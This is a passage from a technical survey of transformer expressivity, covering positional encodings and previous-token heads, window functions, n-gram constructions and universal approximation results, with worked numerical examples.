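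Most recent language models use rotary encodings (RoPE). Each head splits its queries and keys into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the position, adding nothing to the token vectors. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. If a pair turns by θ per token, it turns by iθ in the query at position i and by jθ in the key at position j, so their dot product depends on the positions only through i − j.

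Wendler (2025), in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*, builds a previous-token head by hand. The construction assumes that one coordinate of every token vector equals 1, so that queries and keys can ignore the token. For a lookback of k tokens it works as follows:

1. W_K reads the constant coordinate and produces the same key at every position, with (1, 0) in each pair.
2. W_Q produces the same query at every position, with (cos kθ, −sin kθ) in each pair. This is the key rotated back by k steps.
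3. The rotary encoding turns the key at j to the angle jθ and the query at i to the angle (i − k)θ. They line up exactly when j = i − k.

The score is the sum of cos((i − k − j)θ) over all pairs. When k = 1, the fastest pair alone gives the previous token a score of 1, and gives the current token and the one two places back 0.54 each. It gives the token seven places back 0.96, because the pair has nearly completed a turn. The next pair turns by 0.75 radians per token and gives that token −0.21, so the previous token still has the higher total.

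With 32 pairs, the previous token's score is 1.08 higher than the next-highest scores, as in the table. Wendler tried scale factors of 1, 10 and 100 on sequences of 20 tokens. If we divide the scores by √64 as usual, a factor of 10 gives the previous token about 65% of the weight and a factor of 100 gives it more than 99.99%. Wendler remarks that previous-token heads in real models usually look like the version with a factor of 100.

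In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proved that this type of construction can put as much weight as desired on the previous token, for sequences up to any fixed length, if the queries and keys have large enough norms. They also proved that for any offset and any nonzero query, some key makes the attention score peak at that offset. Rotary encodings therefore do not force attention to fade with distance, although such fading was one of the original arguments for using them.

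The rotations are defined at every position, so attention does not fail abruptly beyond the training length. A short lookback that uses fast pairs involves only angles that already occurred in training. Slow pairs are riskier because longer sequences rotate them to new angles. A head that relies on a single pair fails once the sequence is longer than a full turn, because a second token then lines up with the query. The one-pair construction in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires an angle of at most 2π/n for sequences of length n.

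### Distance penalties and no encoding at all

ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts a(i − j) from the score between the query at position i and the key at position j, where a is a fixed slope for each head. If the queries and keys contribute nothing, the weight at distance D is proportional to e^(−aD). The current token then gets the most weight, so the penalty alone never selects an earlier token. On a long sequence, the previous token gets at most 25% of the weight (at a = log 2), and the token before it gets at most about 15% (at a smaller slope).

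The unequal weights can still preserve the order of the tokens. With a = log 4, the current token and the two before it have weights of ¾, 3/16 and 3/64, and all older tokens together have 1/64. If the tokens are bits, the eight combinations of the latest three give averages that are at least 3/64 apart. Older tokens can raise the average by at most 1/64, so an MLP can recover all three bits from this one number. Recovering each further token takes four times the precision. The averages stop being distinct once the slope falls below log 2, or about 0.69, and the usual slopes are gentler than this. The steepest slope in the eight-head version of ALiBi is ½.

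The penalty is defined for any distance. When it dominates the score, distant tokens receive very little weight in total, so the attention pattern near the current token hardly changes as the sequence grows.

A decoder can also work without positional encoding, because the causal mask provides some information about order. However, one head reading the token embeddings directly is not enough. Barbero and colleagues prove this using a start token followed by the same token twice. At the last position, the two copies have identical keys and so receive equal weight. Each gets less than half, because the start token also receives some weight.

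A head can look back k tokens if there is one layer before it. In that first layer, a head that attends evenly returns 1/i at position i if the start token has value 1 and all others have value 0. The next layer can form (1 − k/i, 1/i), which is linear in 1 and 1/i. This vector points in the same direction as (i − k, 1), and the layer-norm hash needs only the direction. Under hard attention the offset is exact, but the gap between the top two attention scores shrinks like 2/i⁴, which makes the construction impractical for soft attention on long inputs. Barbero and colleagues mention an earlier proof that such models can recover absolute positions, but they consider its use of the universal approximation theorem a practical limitation.

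### Previous-token heads in trained models

Trained models contain heads that look back one token. The clearest example in GPT-2 small is head 11 of layer 4, counting from zero. On average, it gives the previous token about 100 times as much attention as it gives the token at any other fixed distance.

Weaker previous-token heads in layers 1 to 3 give higher scores to later positions and a low score to any token that matches the current one. The mask removes future tokens and the low score rules out the current token, so the previous token has the highest remaining score. This resembles the construction in which a stricter mask hides the current token, except that these heads use a learned penalty instead.

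GPT-2's position vectors help attention favour nearby tokens from the first layer on. Kamoda and colleagues split the first layer's attention scores into six terms and found two that depend only on position. One rises almost linearly towards later positions, much like ALiBi, and the other is wavy, like a sinusoidal encoding. Together they concentrate attention on nearby tokens.

The strong head in layer 4 seems to depend less on the original position vectors. Its attention pattern stays nearly the same when every group of ten neighbouring positions shares one averaged position vector. It appears to use the output of the earlier, less precise heads. It also works less well when the same token occurs twice in a row. GPT-2 small thus seems to develop a precise lookback over several layers, although one head could do it in theory.

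The type of encoding affects how models build these heads. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) compared seven models using the matrix W_QᵀW_K, which determines a head's scores. A matrix that rotates vectors has complex eigenvalues, so Li ranked the heads within each model by the size of the eigenvalues' imaginary parts. In the three rotary models, the five strongest previous-token heads had median ranks between the 79th and 89th percentiles. The medians were between the 14th and 23rd percentiles in three models with learned position vectors, and at the 26th in BLOOM-1b1, which uses ALiBi. All three rotary models had higher medians than the other four, but with seven models even complete separation gives a p-value of 0.029, and only one model used ALiBi.

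Li also removed the rotational part of the scores in one previous-token head of each of the three rotary models. All three lost the ability to continue repeated sequences, a task in which previous-token heads carry out the first step. In small two-layer models that Li trained from scratch, penalizing particular parts of the score matrix delayed this ability but never prevented it. The encoding apparently makes one solution easier to find without ruling out others.

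Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B mostly relies on the slowest rotary pairs, which they think carry information about meaning. Two of the 16 heads in its first layer stood out because they used the fastest pairs. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous token, and their queries and keys closely resemble the hand-built construction. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) describes heads that instead retrieve related tokens from far away. Slow pairs suit these heads because a slow pair's contribution changes little with distance.

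Urrutia and colleagues reached a slightly different conclusion from tests on Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 models. They gave the models a list of 256 people and their favourite colours, swapped entries, and checked whether each head's attention stayed in place or followed the content. Attention that stayed in place was associated with pairs that rotate moderately fast, while the fastest pairs produced nearly uniform attention.

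The disagreement may come from how they measured attention. They averaged it over whole entries, each several tokens long, while the fastest pair completes a turn in about six tokens. Such an average would largely cancel the effect of that pair, even in a head that singles out the previous token. Their experiments with one-pair models do show that frequency matters causally, since these models failed to fetch a token by its position when the pair turned too slowly.

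The useful frequency also depends on how far back the head attends. *AdaRoPE* (2026) used a synthetic task in which a model had to decide whether a marked token lay within a given window. Different window sizes needed different frequencies, and models that could learn their frequencies were more accurate than models with standard frequencies. A previous-token head is the extreme case, with a window of about one token.

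Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) studied lookbacks of varying length in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*. They trained a 12-layer rotary model with one head per layer. In one task, each number in the sequence gave how many places to jump back, and the model had to follow up to four jumps. They proved that a head with a single rotary pair can perform one such jump, up to a fixed sequence length. In their construction, all keys point in the same direction, and each number has its own query angle. The trained model's queries and keys formed a similar pattern.

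In a second task, the model followed matching letters instead of distances. It could solve this task on much longer sequences than the number task, and tests on existing language models showed the same difference. The result concerns jumps of many different lengths, so it does not imply that a head that always looks back one token fails on sequences that are equally short.

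## Can one layer compute any function of a few recent tokens?

One transformer layer can compute any function of the last k tokens if it has k − 1 heads and a large enough MLP. Each head copies one earlier token into its own slot of the vector at the current position. The MLP comes after attention in the same layer, so it can use all the slots to look up the function's value.

### The running example, solved

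The task is to output f(tᵢ, tᵢ₋₁, tᵢ₋₂), where the tokens are bits and f is arbitrary. Two heads, seven embedding dimensions and eight hidden units are enough. The vector at position i starts as

(tᵢ, 1, i, i², 0, 0, 0)

The first number comes from the token and the next three from the positional encoding. The zeros are empty slots for tᵢ₋₁, tᵢ₋₂ and the result. Both heads use the quadratic scores from the previous section:

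- Head 1 has the query (i − 1, 1) and the key (2j, −j²), and writes tⱼ into the fifth slot.
- Head 2 has the query (i − 2, 1) and the same key, and writes tⱼ into the sixth slot.

With hard attention, the heads copy exactly the tokens one and two places back. A single start token with value 0 at position 0 can replace the k padding tokens for a window of any length, because a head whose target position doesn't exist attends to the available position nearest to it.

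The MLP is the lookup table with eight units. It reads the first, fifth and sixth numbers and adds its output to the seventh. For three-bit parity and the sequence 1 1 0 1 0 0, the layer computes:

| Position i | tᵢ | Head 1 copies | Head 2 copies | Unit that fires | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 1 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 0 1 | 0 |
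| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 | 1 |

At position 4, for example, head 1 gives positions 0 to 4 the scores 0, 5, 8, 9 and 8, so it copies t₃. Head 2 gives them 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0, so it copies t₂. Attention changes the vector from (1, 1, 4, 16, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 4, 16, 0, 1, 0), and the MLP adds 0 to the last number.

With soft attention, the slots hold approximate values. If we scale the queries by 3, each target again gets at least about 91% of the weight, so a slot that should hold 0 holds at most 0.09 and a slot that should hold 1 holds at least 0.91. The correct unit's value can drop from 1 to as low as 0.82. A wrong unit can now fire if its pattern differs from the input in just one of the two copied bits, but its value is at most 0.09, and no two wrong units fire at once. The output is therefore at least 0.82 when f is 1 and at most 0.09 when f is 0.

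Comparing the output with ½ gives the right answer. If a later layer needs an exact bit, we can replace each unit by two. Writing s for the unit's sum before the ReLU, the pair computes

(ReLU(s − 0.1) − ReLU(s − 0.8)) / 0.7

This is exactly 0 when s is at most 0.1 and exactly 1 when s is at least 0.8, so 16 hidden units remove the error. This works at any sequence length for which the model can store i².

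### The same layer with 50,000 tokens

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is closer to that of a real language model. With one-hot vectors, each slot needs 50,000 numbers. Sixteen bits are enough to give each token its own binary code, since they allow 65,536 codes. Three slots then need 48 numbers, and the constant, i, i² and the result take four more.

| | Bits (V = 2) | 50,000 tokens, one-hot | 50,000 tokens, 16-bit codes |
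|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Embedding dimension | 7 | 150,004 | 52 |
| Hidden units | 8 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ |

With 16-bit codes, each unit compares 48 bits with its pattern as before. The errors in the 32 copied bits add up, so soft attention has to be sharper. Making neighbouring scores differ by 6 keeps the total error below 0.16.

The codes shrink the embedding almost 3,000-fold, but the table still has one row for each of the 50,000³ combinations. A more efficient MLP could share units between rows, but the counting bound limits how much this can save. With 52 dimensions and 16-bit weights, a hidden unit and its weights hold about 1,700 bits, so an MLP that can be set to compute any yes-or-no function of three tokens needs at least 74 billion hidden units.

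More layers would not reduce that total. A hundred layers of this width would still need about 740 million units each. One layer already brings all the relevant tokens together, so the obstacle to computing an arbitrary window function is the size of the MLP.

Functions with some structure can need far fewer hidden units than a table. To test whether the current token equals the previous one, the MLP can compute ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) for each pair of corresponding code bits a and b. The sum over all 16 pairs is 0 if the tokens are equal and at least 1 otherwise. This takes 32 hidden units, while a table for two tokens would take 2.5 billion.

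### N-gram language models

An n-gram language model predicts each token from only the n − 1 tokens before it. It is a window function whose output is a probability distribution over the next token. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, proved that for every n-gram model, some transformer with hard attention assigns each string exactly the same probability as the n-gram model does.

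Their main construction has one layer and n − 1 heads, one for each token of the history. (The most recent token is already in the vector at the current position, so n − 2 heads would be enough.) The code for position t is the unit vector (√(1/t), √(1 − 1/t)). The head that looks back h places compares the code for t with the code for j + h, for each position j. Their dot product reaches its maximum of 1 only when the codes are equal, which happens at j = t − h. The MLP then has one unit for each possible history. The final matrix has one column per history, containing the logarithms of the next-token probabilities, and the softmax turns these back into probabilities.

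Svete and Cotterell also give two constructions with only one head per layer:

- With n − 1 layers, each layer looks back one place and copies the tokens collected there, shifted by one slot. After the last layer, the whole history is in the vector.
- With a single layer, the head spreads its attention over the n − 1 tokens and encodes their order in the digits of the retrieved numbers. A deeper MLP, with n − 1 layers of its own, decodes them. The positional encoding contains 10⁻ᵗ, so the number of bits per stored number grows in proportion to the length of the string.

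They argue that examining individual heads is not enough to tell whether a transformer has learned an n-gram model, since such different networks can compute the same one. They ran no experiments and do not suggest that trained models use these mechanisms.

They extend the result for n − 1 heads to sparse attention, which replaces the softmax with a function that can give low-scoring positions a weight of exactly zero. This needs unbounded positional encodings and a nonlinear change to the scores. They don't cover soft attention, because it gives every visible token some weight, but they conjecture that it can approximate language models whose strings have a finite average length. For n-gram models, the two-unit trick from the running example recovers the history exactly from soft attention, so the next-token probabilities are exact rather than approximate. This requires quadratic scores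 that are sharp enough for the given n and a model that can store i² at every length.

The size of these models again comes from the table. The vectors inside the layer need a dimension proportional to n times the vocabulary size. The final vector has one entry for each history, or 2.5 billion entries for a trigram model over 50,000 tokens. The final matrix contains a log-probability for each of the 50,000 possible next tokens after each history, for a total of 1.25 × 10¹⁴.

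### Covering a long window with few heads

Shifting one token per layer wastes most of what attention can carry. A head can copy everything stored at the position it attends to, so the window can double with every layer:

1. In the first layer, the head looks back 1 place. Each vector then holds 2 tokens.
2. In the second layer, it looks back 2 places and copies both tokens it finds there. Each vector then holds 4 tokens.
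3. In layer ℓ, it looks back 2^(ℓ−1) places and copies all 2^(ℓ−1) tokens stored there. Each vector then holds 2^ℓ tokens.

One head per layer therefore covers a window of k tokens in log₂ k layers, rounded up. With H heads per layer, the window grows by a factor of H + 1 each time, because a position keeps its own block and receives H more. L layers thus cover (H + 1)ᴸ tokens. No arrangement can do better if each head attends to a single position. For a window of 1,024 tokens, the options include:

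| Heads per layer | Layers | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

In every case, the final vector must hold the whole window if f is arbitrary. With 16-bit codes and one bit per entry, 1,024 tokens need 16,384 entries, 32 times the embedding dimension of the original transformer. If each entry stores 16 bits, 1,024 entries are enough in principle, but the MLP then has to unpack them. Earlier layers can use smaller vectors, since the space needed doubles from one layer to the next.

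A function that can be computed in stages, such as the parity of the last 1,024 bits, doesn't need this space. Each position can store just the parity a of its block so far, and in each layer the head can fetch the parity b of the block before it. The MLP adds ReLU(b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1) to the slot that holds a, which changes it to the parity of the combined block, and subtracts ReLU(b) from the slot that holds b, which empties it. Ten layers with one head and two hidden units each are enough. A single layer would need 1,023 heads and, with the shortcut for parity, 1,024 hidden units. Depth greatly reduces the size needed for parity, but an arbitrary function of the same 1,024 bits would need an impossibly large network at any depth.

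### Tokens at fixed distances

The relevant tokens need not be next to each other. Wang and E study functions of the form

f(xₜ, xₜ₋T₁, …, xₜ₋T_M)

where the M distances are fixed but may be long. They prove that one layer can approximate such a function even if its queries and keys are zero, so that attention depends only on distance. They consider two kinds of penalty on distant tokens. The linear kind is that of ALiBi, while the logarithmic kind subtracts a multiple of the logarithm of the distance.

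One head with such a penalty cannot isolate a distant token, but a weighted sum of heads can, because the output matrices may give some heads negative weight. For example, (½)ᴰ − (¼)ᴰ combines two ALiBi-style heads with different slopes. It is 0 for the current token, 0.25 at distance 1, 0.19 at distance 2 and 0.11 at distance 3, so it peaks at the previous token. More heads make the peak sharper and can place it further back. The proof reduces this to fitting a polynomial to a narrow bump, for which error bounds have been known since 1930.

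The total error is at most the MLP error plus the attention error multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of f, which measures how fast f can change. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the MLP error is ‖f‖_B / √m. The attention error, for any whole number r, is at most

C(r) · Sʳ⁺¹ / Hʳ

where C(r) is a constant that depends on r. For the linear penalty, S is the sum of e^(0.01T) over all the distances T, and for the logarithmic penalty it is the sum of T^1.01. When r is large, the number of heads needed grows roughly in proportion to S. For one token 1,000 places back, S is about 22,000 with the linear penalty and 1,070 with the logarithmic one.

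These are upper bounds, and they are high because of the kind of attention Wang and E chose. With the quadratic position code, one head per token is enough at any distance. The theorem also assumes that f has a finite Barron norm and a finite Lipschitz constant. For most functions of many bits, the Barron norm is very large, so the size of the lookup table reappears in the MLP term.

Wang and E trained one-layer models without queries and keys on random sequences of 1,000 values, each +1 or −1. When the target was the sum of the values at positions 48, 56 and 99, going from 2 heads to 64 reduced the loss from 1.16 to less than one millionth, while going from 2 hidden units to 256 did not help. When the target was a sum of 64 random ReLU units applied to the value at position 99, going from 8 hidden units to 512 reduced the loss from 0.49 to 0.002, while adding heads did not help.

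They take this as evidence that heads retrieve tokens and the MLP computes the function. The experiment with heads supports that fairly well, but the MLP experiment is weaker evidence about expressive power. A function of a single two-valued input takes only two values, so two hidden units can represent it. The failure with 8 units probably came from training.

If the embedding dimension is fixed, adding heads makes each one smaller. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance–Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers*, derived an error bound with one term that falls as each token gets more heads and another that rises when a head is too small to carry the token's whole vector. They tested it on a window task in which the model outputs the sum of the previous four tokens, each a vector of 8 random numbers. With 256 dimensions, the best choice according to the bound is eight heads of 8 dimensions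 for each token, or 32 heads in all. This also gave the lowest error in a trained one-layer model. Four sharp heads could do this task in principle, so the best number of heads for training can be much larger than the number needed to express the function.

### Distances that depend on the tokens

Sometimes a model must read one token to determine which token to read next. Wang and E give an example with values +1 and −1. The current value determines the first distance, which is 1 for +1 and 2 for −1. The value retrieved there determines a second distance by the same rule, again counted from the current position. The output is the product of the current value and the two retrieved values. If the latest three values, from newest to oldest, are +1, −1 and −1, the model reads −1 one place back, then −1 two places back, and outputs +1.

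The theorem shows that K + 1 layers are enough for K nested distances, and that one further layer can retrieve all the remaining tokens in parallel if their distances don't depend on one another. The example has two nested distances, so three layers are enough. In each step, an MLP computes the next distance and the following attention step fetches the token. The MLP has to be wide enough that rounding removes all the error in the distance it computes. The theorem doesn't show that fewer layers would fail.

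The proof uses attention without the division that normally makes the softmax weights add up to 1. The model shifts its peak to the required distance by multiplying each head's weights by a factor that depends on the current token. Ordinary softmax would cancel this factor because all the weights at a position share it, so the construction would not work there as it stands.

Quadratic scores avoid the problem. If the vector at position i contains the required distance g, the next layer can use the query (i − g, 1), which is linear in i, g and 1. This works with ordinary attention and one head per retrieved token. It can also reduce the example from three layers to two, because the token's embedding can already contain the distance that depends only on the current token.

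Wang and E also show that extra layers can replace width when the distances are not nested. If all M distances depend only on the current token, two layers are enough, but the required MLP width grows with the sum of the complexities of the M distance functions, measured by their squared Barron norms for the linear penalty. With M + 1 layers, the model can handle one distance at a time, and the width only has to match the most complex function. For ten equally complex functions, each layer can be a tenth as wide, but the computation is spread over ten layers instead of one, so the total number of hidden units stays about the same.

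To test whether language requires nested lookups, Wang and E trained small models on about a billion tokens of web text. A one-layer model with 26 million parameters reached a loss of 5.796. Adding heads lowered the loss to 5.660 at 32 million parameters, while an eight-layer model of that size reached 4.994. Removing queries and keys raised the eight-layer model's loss to 5.274, but raised the one-layer model's only to 5.830. Adding layers helped much more than adding heads, which fits the idea that text requires nested lookups, but depth could have lowered the loss for other reasons, and the models were tiny by current standards.

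### Too few heads for the features

In all these tasks, position or an earlier token determines where each head should look. Heads can also search the whole sequence for the token that best matches some criterion. In *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025) studied one-layer models on tasks that combine the results of D such searches. With D = 2, for example, the task could be to add the largest and smallest numbers in a sequence. If the model has D heads of two dimensions each, each head can do one search, and the number of parameters grows only polynomially as the allowed error ε shrinks.

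With fewer than D heads, some head must handle several features. Attention then maps clearly different sequences to almost the same vector, and the MLP must separate them. As the error ε shrinks, the number of parameters must grow at least like (1/ε)^q, where q is proportional to the sequence length. For two features, 1,000 numbers and one head with two dimensions, q = 61, so halving the error multiplies this lower bound by about 2 × 10¹⁸. The proof assumes that the weights and embedded tokens have bounded size, since otherwise the MLP could magnify tiny differences.

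One head is enough if its vector is long enough to hold the entire sequence, because the MLP can then compute the function from that vector. The lower bound also doesn't apply to a window of a few tokens, since each feature in the theorem is a minimum over at least a quarter of the sequence.

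## Can a shallow transformer approximate any function of the whole input?

A few heads can collect all the tokens that a window function depends on, but a function of the whole input may depend on all N tokens. Universal approximation theorems show that transformers can approximate any continuous function of this kind as closely as desired, even when only one layer uses attention. However, this requires large MLPs and high numerical precision.

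Suppose each token is a vector of d numbers between 0 and 1, and X stands for all N vectors together. Let f be a continuous function that turns X into N new vectors. The theorem states that for every such f and every ε > 0, some transformer g satisfies

(∫ ‖f(X) − g(X)‖² dX)^(1/2) < ε

We fix the function, the length N and the error ε before choosing the network, so the network may depend on all three. The integral averages the squared error over all inputs, so g may be badly wrong on a small fraction of them.

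### A code for every token in its context

Kajitsuka and Sato (2023), in *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?*, credit the first proof to Yun and colleagues, who published it in 2019. It has three stages:

1. MLPs round every input number down to a multiple of a small step δ. Only finitely many sequences remain, and f hardly varies among the inputs that round to the same one.
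2. Attention layers give every token a code that depends on the token and on the whole sequence around it. No two different sequences share a code.
3. MLPs look up each code and output the value that f should have there.

Plain networks don't need the second stage. In it, Yun and colleagues first combine the d rounded numbers of each token into a single number, which has δ^(−d) possible values. The attention layers then go through these values from smallest to largest, one layer per value. Each layer changes only the tokens that hold its value, adding to them a multiple of the difference between the largest and smallest numbers currently in the sequence.

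Two attention heads can single out the tokens with a chosen value. In each head, tokens above a threshold attend to the largest number and tokens below it attend to the smallest. One head's threshold is just below the chosen value and the other's is just above it. The layer subtracts one head's output from the other's, which cancels the outputs at every token except those with the chosen value.

For example, let the possible values be 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let the multiple be 4. In the sequence 1 3, the 1 becomes 1 + 4 · 2 = 9, and then the 3 becomes 3 + 4 · (9 − 3) = 27. In the sequence 2 3, the 2 becomes 6 and the 3 becomes 15. The token 3 gets a different number in each context, and the largest number in the sequence identifies the pair. A final attention layer adds a large multiple of this largest number to every position, so every token's code depends on the whole sequence.

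The sequence 3 1 gives the same two codes as 1 3, in the opposite order. Without positional encodings, the construction can therefore approximate only functions for which reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. One encoding that removes this restriction adds i to all d numbers at position i. Every position then has its own range of values, which also rules out duplicate tokens.

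The proof needs about δ^(−d) attention layers, where δ is the step size and d is the number of values per token. With δ = 0.1 and d = 10, that is 10 billion layers. Kim and colleagues later reduced the number to 2N, where N is the number of tokens in the sequence, but this is still 2,000 layers for 1,000 tokens.

### One softmax head is enough to make the codes

Kajitsuka and Sato traced these large numbers to using softmax to approximate hard attention. They proved that one layer of hard attention cannot produce the codes, however many heads it has. For example, take the sequences 1 2 5 6 and 1 3 4 6, where each token is a single number. At the token 1, a head scores each token by multiplying its number by a constant, so hard attention returns the largest number, the smallest, or, if the constant is zero, the average of all four. These are 6, 1 and 3.5 in both sequences, so the layer's output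 at the token 1 is the same in both.

Softmax also gives some weight to the middle tokens. If each token's score equals the number itself, the head returns about 5.66 for the first sequence and 5.62 for the second. Every token affects the average, so one number can distinguish the sequences.

The general construction works the same way. The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V all have rank 1, so the head reduces each token to a single number before comparing or averaging tokens. If a is the list of these numbers, suitably scaled, the head returns the sum of its entries weighted by softmax(a). Kajitsuka and Sato proved that this sum differs for any two different lists if the entries are far enough apart. The residual connection then combines the sum with the token's own vector, which gives a code for the token in its context. The tokens in a sequence must all be different, which a positional encoding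 ensures.

A single layer with one head can therefore memorise any finite set of sequences. For S sequences of length N, it needs roughly 2dNS weights. Nearly all of them are in the MLP, which has to assign an output to as many as NS codes. A million sequences of 1,000 tokens with d = 512 would need about a trillion weights.

For continuous inputs, the construction needs another MLP before the attention step to round them. A transformer layer starts with attention, so this amounts to two layers with the attention in the first switched off. Kajitsuka and Sato left open whether a network without the first MLP is also universal.

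The codes can be extremely close together. For example, the 16 possible sequences of four bits can be represented with the numbers 1 to 8, using a separate pair of numbers for each position. The theorem's formula then guarantees a gap of only about e^(−1,900,000) between codes, and the model would need about 2.7 million bits per number to represent differences that small. This is a worst-case guarantee. Well-chosen weights can give much larger gaps, as the gap of 0.04 in the small example suggests, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that 16 or 32 bits per number are enough.

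Kajitsuka and Sato also trained models with rank-1 attention to label the words in a standard collection of news text. The one-layer model reached 98.7% accuracy on its training data after 800 passes through that data, but it learned much more slowly than models with three or six layers. They suspect that depth mainly speeds up learning on such tasks.

### How the size grows with accuracy

He, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers*, calculated how many layers this kind of construction needs. They consider functions that satisfy

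|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K ‖x − y‖^α

for some constant K and some α between 0 and 1. A larger α means a smoother function, and α = 1 means that f changes by at most K times the distance moved. The input has d₀ = dN numbers in total. They proved that a transformer of fixed width can approximate every such function to within ε if its number of layers is on the order of

ε^(−d₀/α)

Only one layer uses attention, with a single softmax head. The other layers are MLPs, most of which look up outputs. With M steps per input number, the lookup takes 2N · M^(d₀) + 1 layers. Width can replace some of this depth, because the entries of the lookup table can sit side by side instead of in successive layers. The number of layers times the width only needs to be on the order of ε^(−d₀/α), as long as there are at least six layers and the width is at least 4d.

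He and colleagues also proved that, at fixed width, the number of layers must be at least on the order of ε^(−d₀/(4α)). For four tokens of two numbers each, with α = 1 and ε = 0.1, the upper bound is 100 million layers and the lower bound is 100, ignoring constants. For eight tokens, the bounds are 10¹⁶ and 10,000.

The lower bound allows weights of unlimited precision. If each weight has p bits, a counting argument like the one for MLPs gives a stronger result. This class contains at least 2 to the power c · ε^(−d₀/α) functions that differ from one another by more than 2ε, for some constant c. The network needs a different setting of its weights for each of them, so its parameters must hold at least c · ε^(−d₀/α) bits in total. At ordinary precision, the larger of the two bounds is therefore close to the truth for a network of fixed width. The construction, however, assumes much higher precision,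 because it uses the closely spaced codes of Kajitsuka and Sato.

Real inputs fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, which may explain why practical models can be so much smaller. Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, assume that the data lie on a D-dimensional curved surface inside the full d₀-dimensional space. In their theorem, the number of heads grows like ε^(−D/α), so the exponent no longer contains d₀. The number of transformer layers is proportional to log D and doesn't depend on ε. But the MLP inside each transformer layer may have several layers, and their number grows with log(1/ε).

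Havrilla and Liao's theory predicts that, if α = 1, the squared error falls with the number n of training examples as n^(−2/(2 + D)). They trained language models with 125 million parameters on three collections of text and code and found exponents between 0.1 and 0.15, within 0.02 of the predictions. Such exponents correspond to values of D between 11 and 18. However, they estimated D from the final-layer vectors of a trained model, so the estimate depends on how the model represents the text as well as on the text itself. Their predictions for model size were less accurate.

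### One head or many

Kajitsuka and Sato need only one head, yet Yu and colleagues prove that with too few heads, the number of parameters must grow exponentially with sequence length. The results are compatible because Kajitsuka and Sato allow MLP weights large enough to magnify tiny differences between codes, while Yu and colleagues bound the weights.

The proof finds a part of the input space that no head focuses on and builds many sequences that differ only there. There are too many of these sequences for the head outputs to keep them all well apart, so two of them must give almost the same vector after attention, even though their target values differ by at least 3ε.

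The restriction to functions that combine D separate searches is fairly mild, because Yu and colleagues proved that such functions can approximate any continuous function of the sequence if D is large enough. The bound depends strongly on head size. In the earlier example with two searches and 1,000 tokens, enlarging the single head from two dimensions to 64 lowers the exponent of 1/ε from 61 to 2.8. But with a million tokens, the exponent for the 64-dimensional head is nearly 3,800.

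One head is still enough if each embedding vector is large enough to hold the whole sequence, which means at least Nd entries for N tokens of d numbers each. The token at position i fills only slot i of its vector. The head attends evenly to all positions, so its output contains every token in its own slot, divided by N. This needs no finely tuned attention, but with 1,000 tokens of 512 numbers each, the vector has 512,000 entries. The model must also place each token in the slot for its position, and adding a position vector to the token vector cannot do this on its own.

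Yu and colleagues varied the number of heads in one-layer models that had to compute the sum of four maxima, each taken over the whole sequence. The error grew with sequence length when the models had fewer than four heads, but hardly depended on length when they had four or more. They found similar transitions at about 12 heads in a two-layer text-retrieval model and at about 10 in a four-layer image classifier. In those two models, each added head also made the embedding longer, so the number of heads may not be the only cause.

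### Heads in place of hidden units

Attention can take over the MLP's work too. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, replace each hidden unit by one head with a single dimension. Let x be the unit's weighted sum at some position. A special mask lets the position attend only to itself and to an extra "bias" token:

1. The score is 0 for the position itself and −x for the bias token.
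2. The softmax gives the position itself a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−x)).
3. The value is x at the position itself and 0 at the bias token, so the head returns x/(1 + e^(−x)).

This is the SiLU function, which many models use in place of ReLU. With steeper weights it approximates ReLU as closely as desired. The output matrix then multiplies the result by the unit's output weights.

Each new head has no more weights than the unit it replaces, but the model needs many more heads. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each layer and would need another 49,152 per layer. Each new head would also compute scores for pairs of positions that the mask then discards.

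Huben and Morris show that the ordinary causal mask also works if the vectors have N extra dimensions to mark the position and the scores include an added term large enough to outweigh all others. They estimate that this term would have to exceed a billion for GPT-2.

A transformer doesn't need MLPs to be universal. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) proves that two attention layers, or one attention layer followed by another softmax, can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences.

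### Fixed weights and a changing embedding

We can even fix all of a transformer's weights except the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) constructs a transformer whose internal weights are all fixed at 0 or 1. We can choose its embedding matrix so that it computes exactly the same function as any attention-only transformer with the same number of heads and layers, up to a given size.

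The construction follows the paths that information can take through the target model, where each path passes through one head per layer. A target with L layers of H heads has Hᴸ such paths. The embedding reserves a block of coordinates for each path and stores the product of the target's weights for that path there. The fixed matrices only select the right blocks.

If the target has embedding dimension d and heads of dimension d_k, the fixed transformer needs an embedding dimension of

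(L + 1) · max(2d_k, d) for H = 1

2d_k(H + H² + … + Hᴸ) + Hᴸd for H ≥ 2

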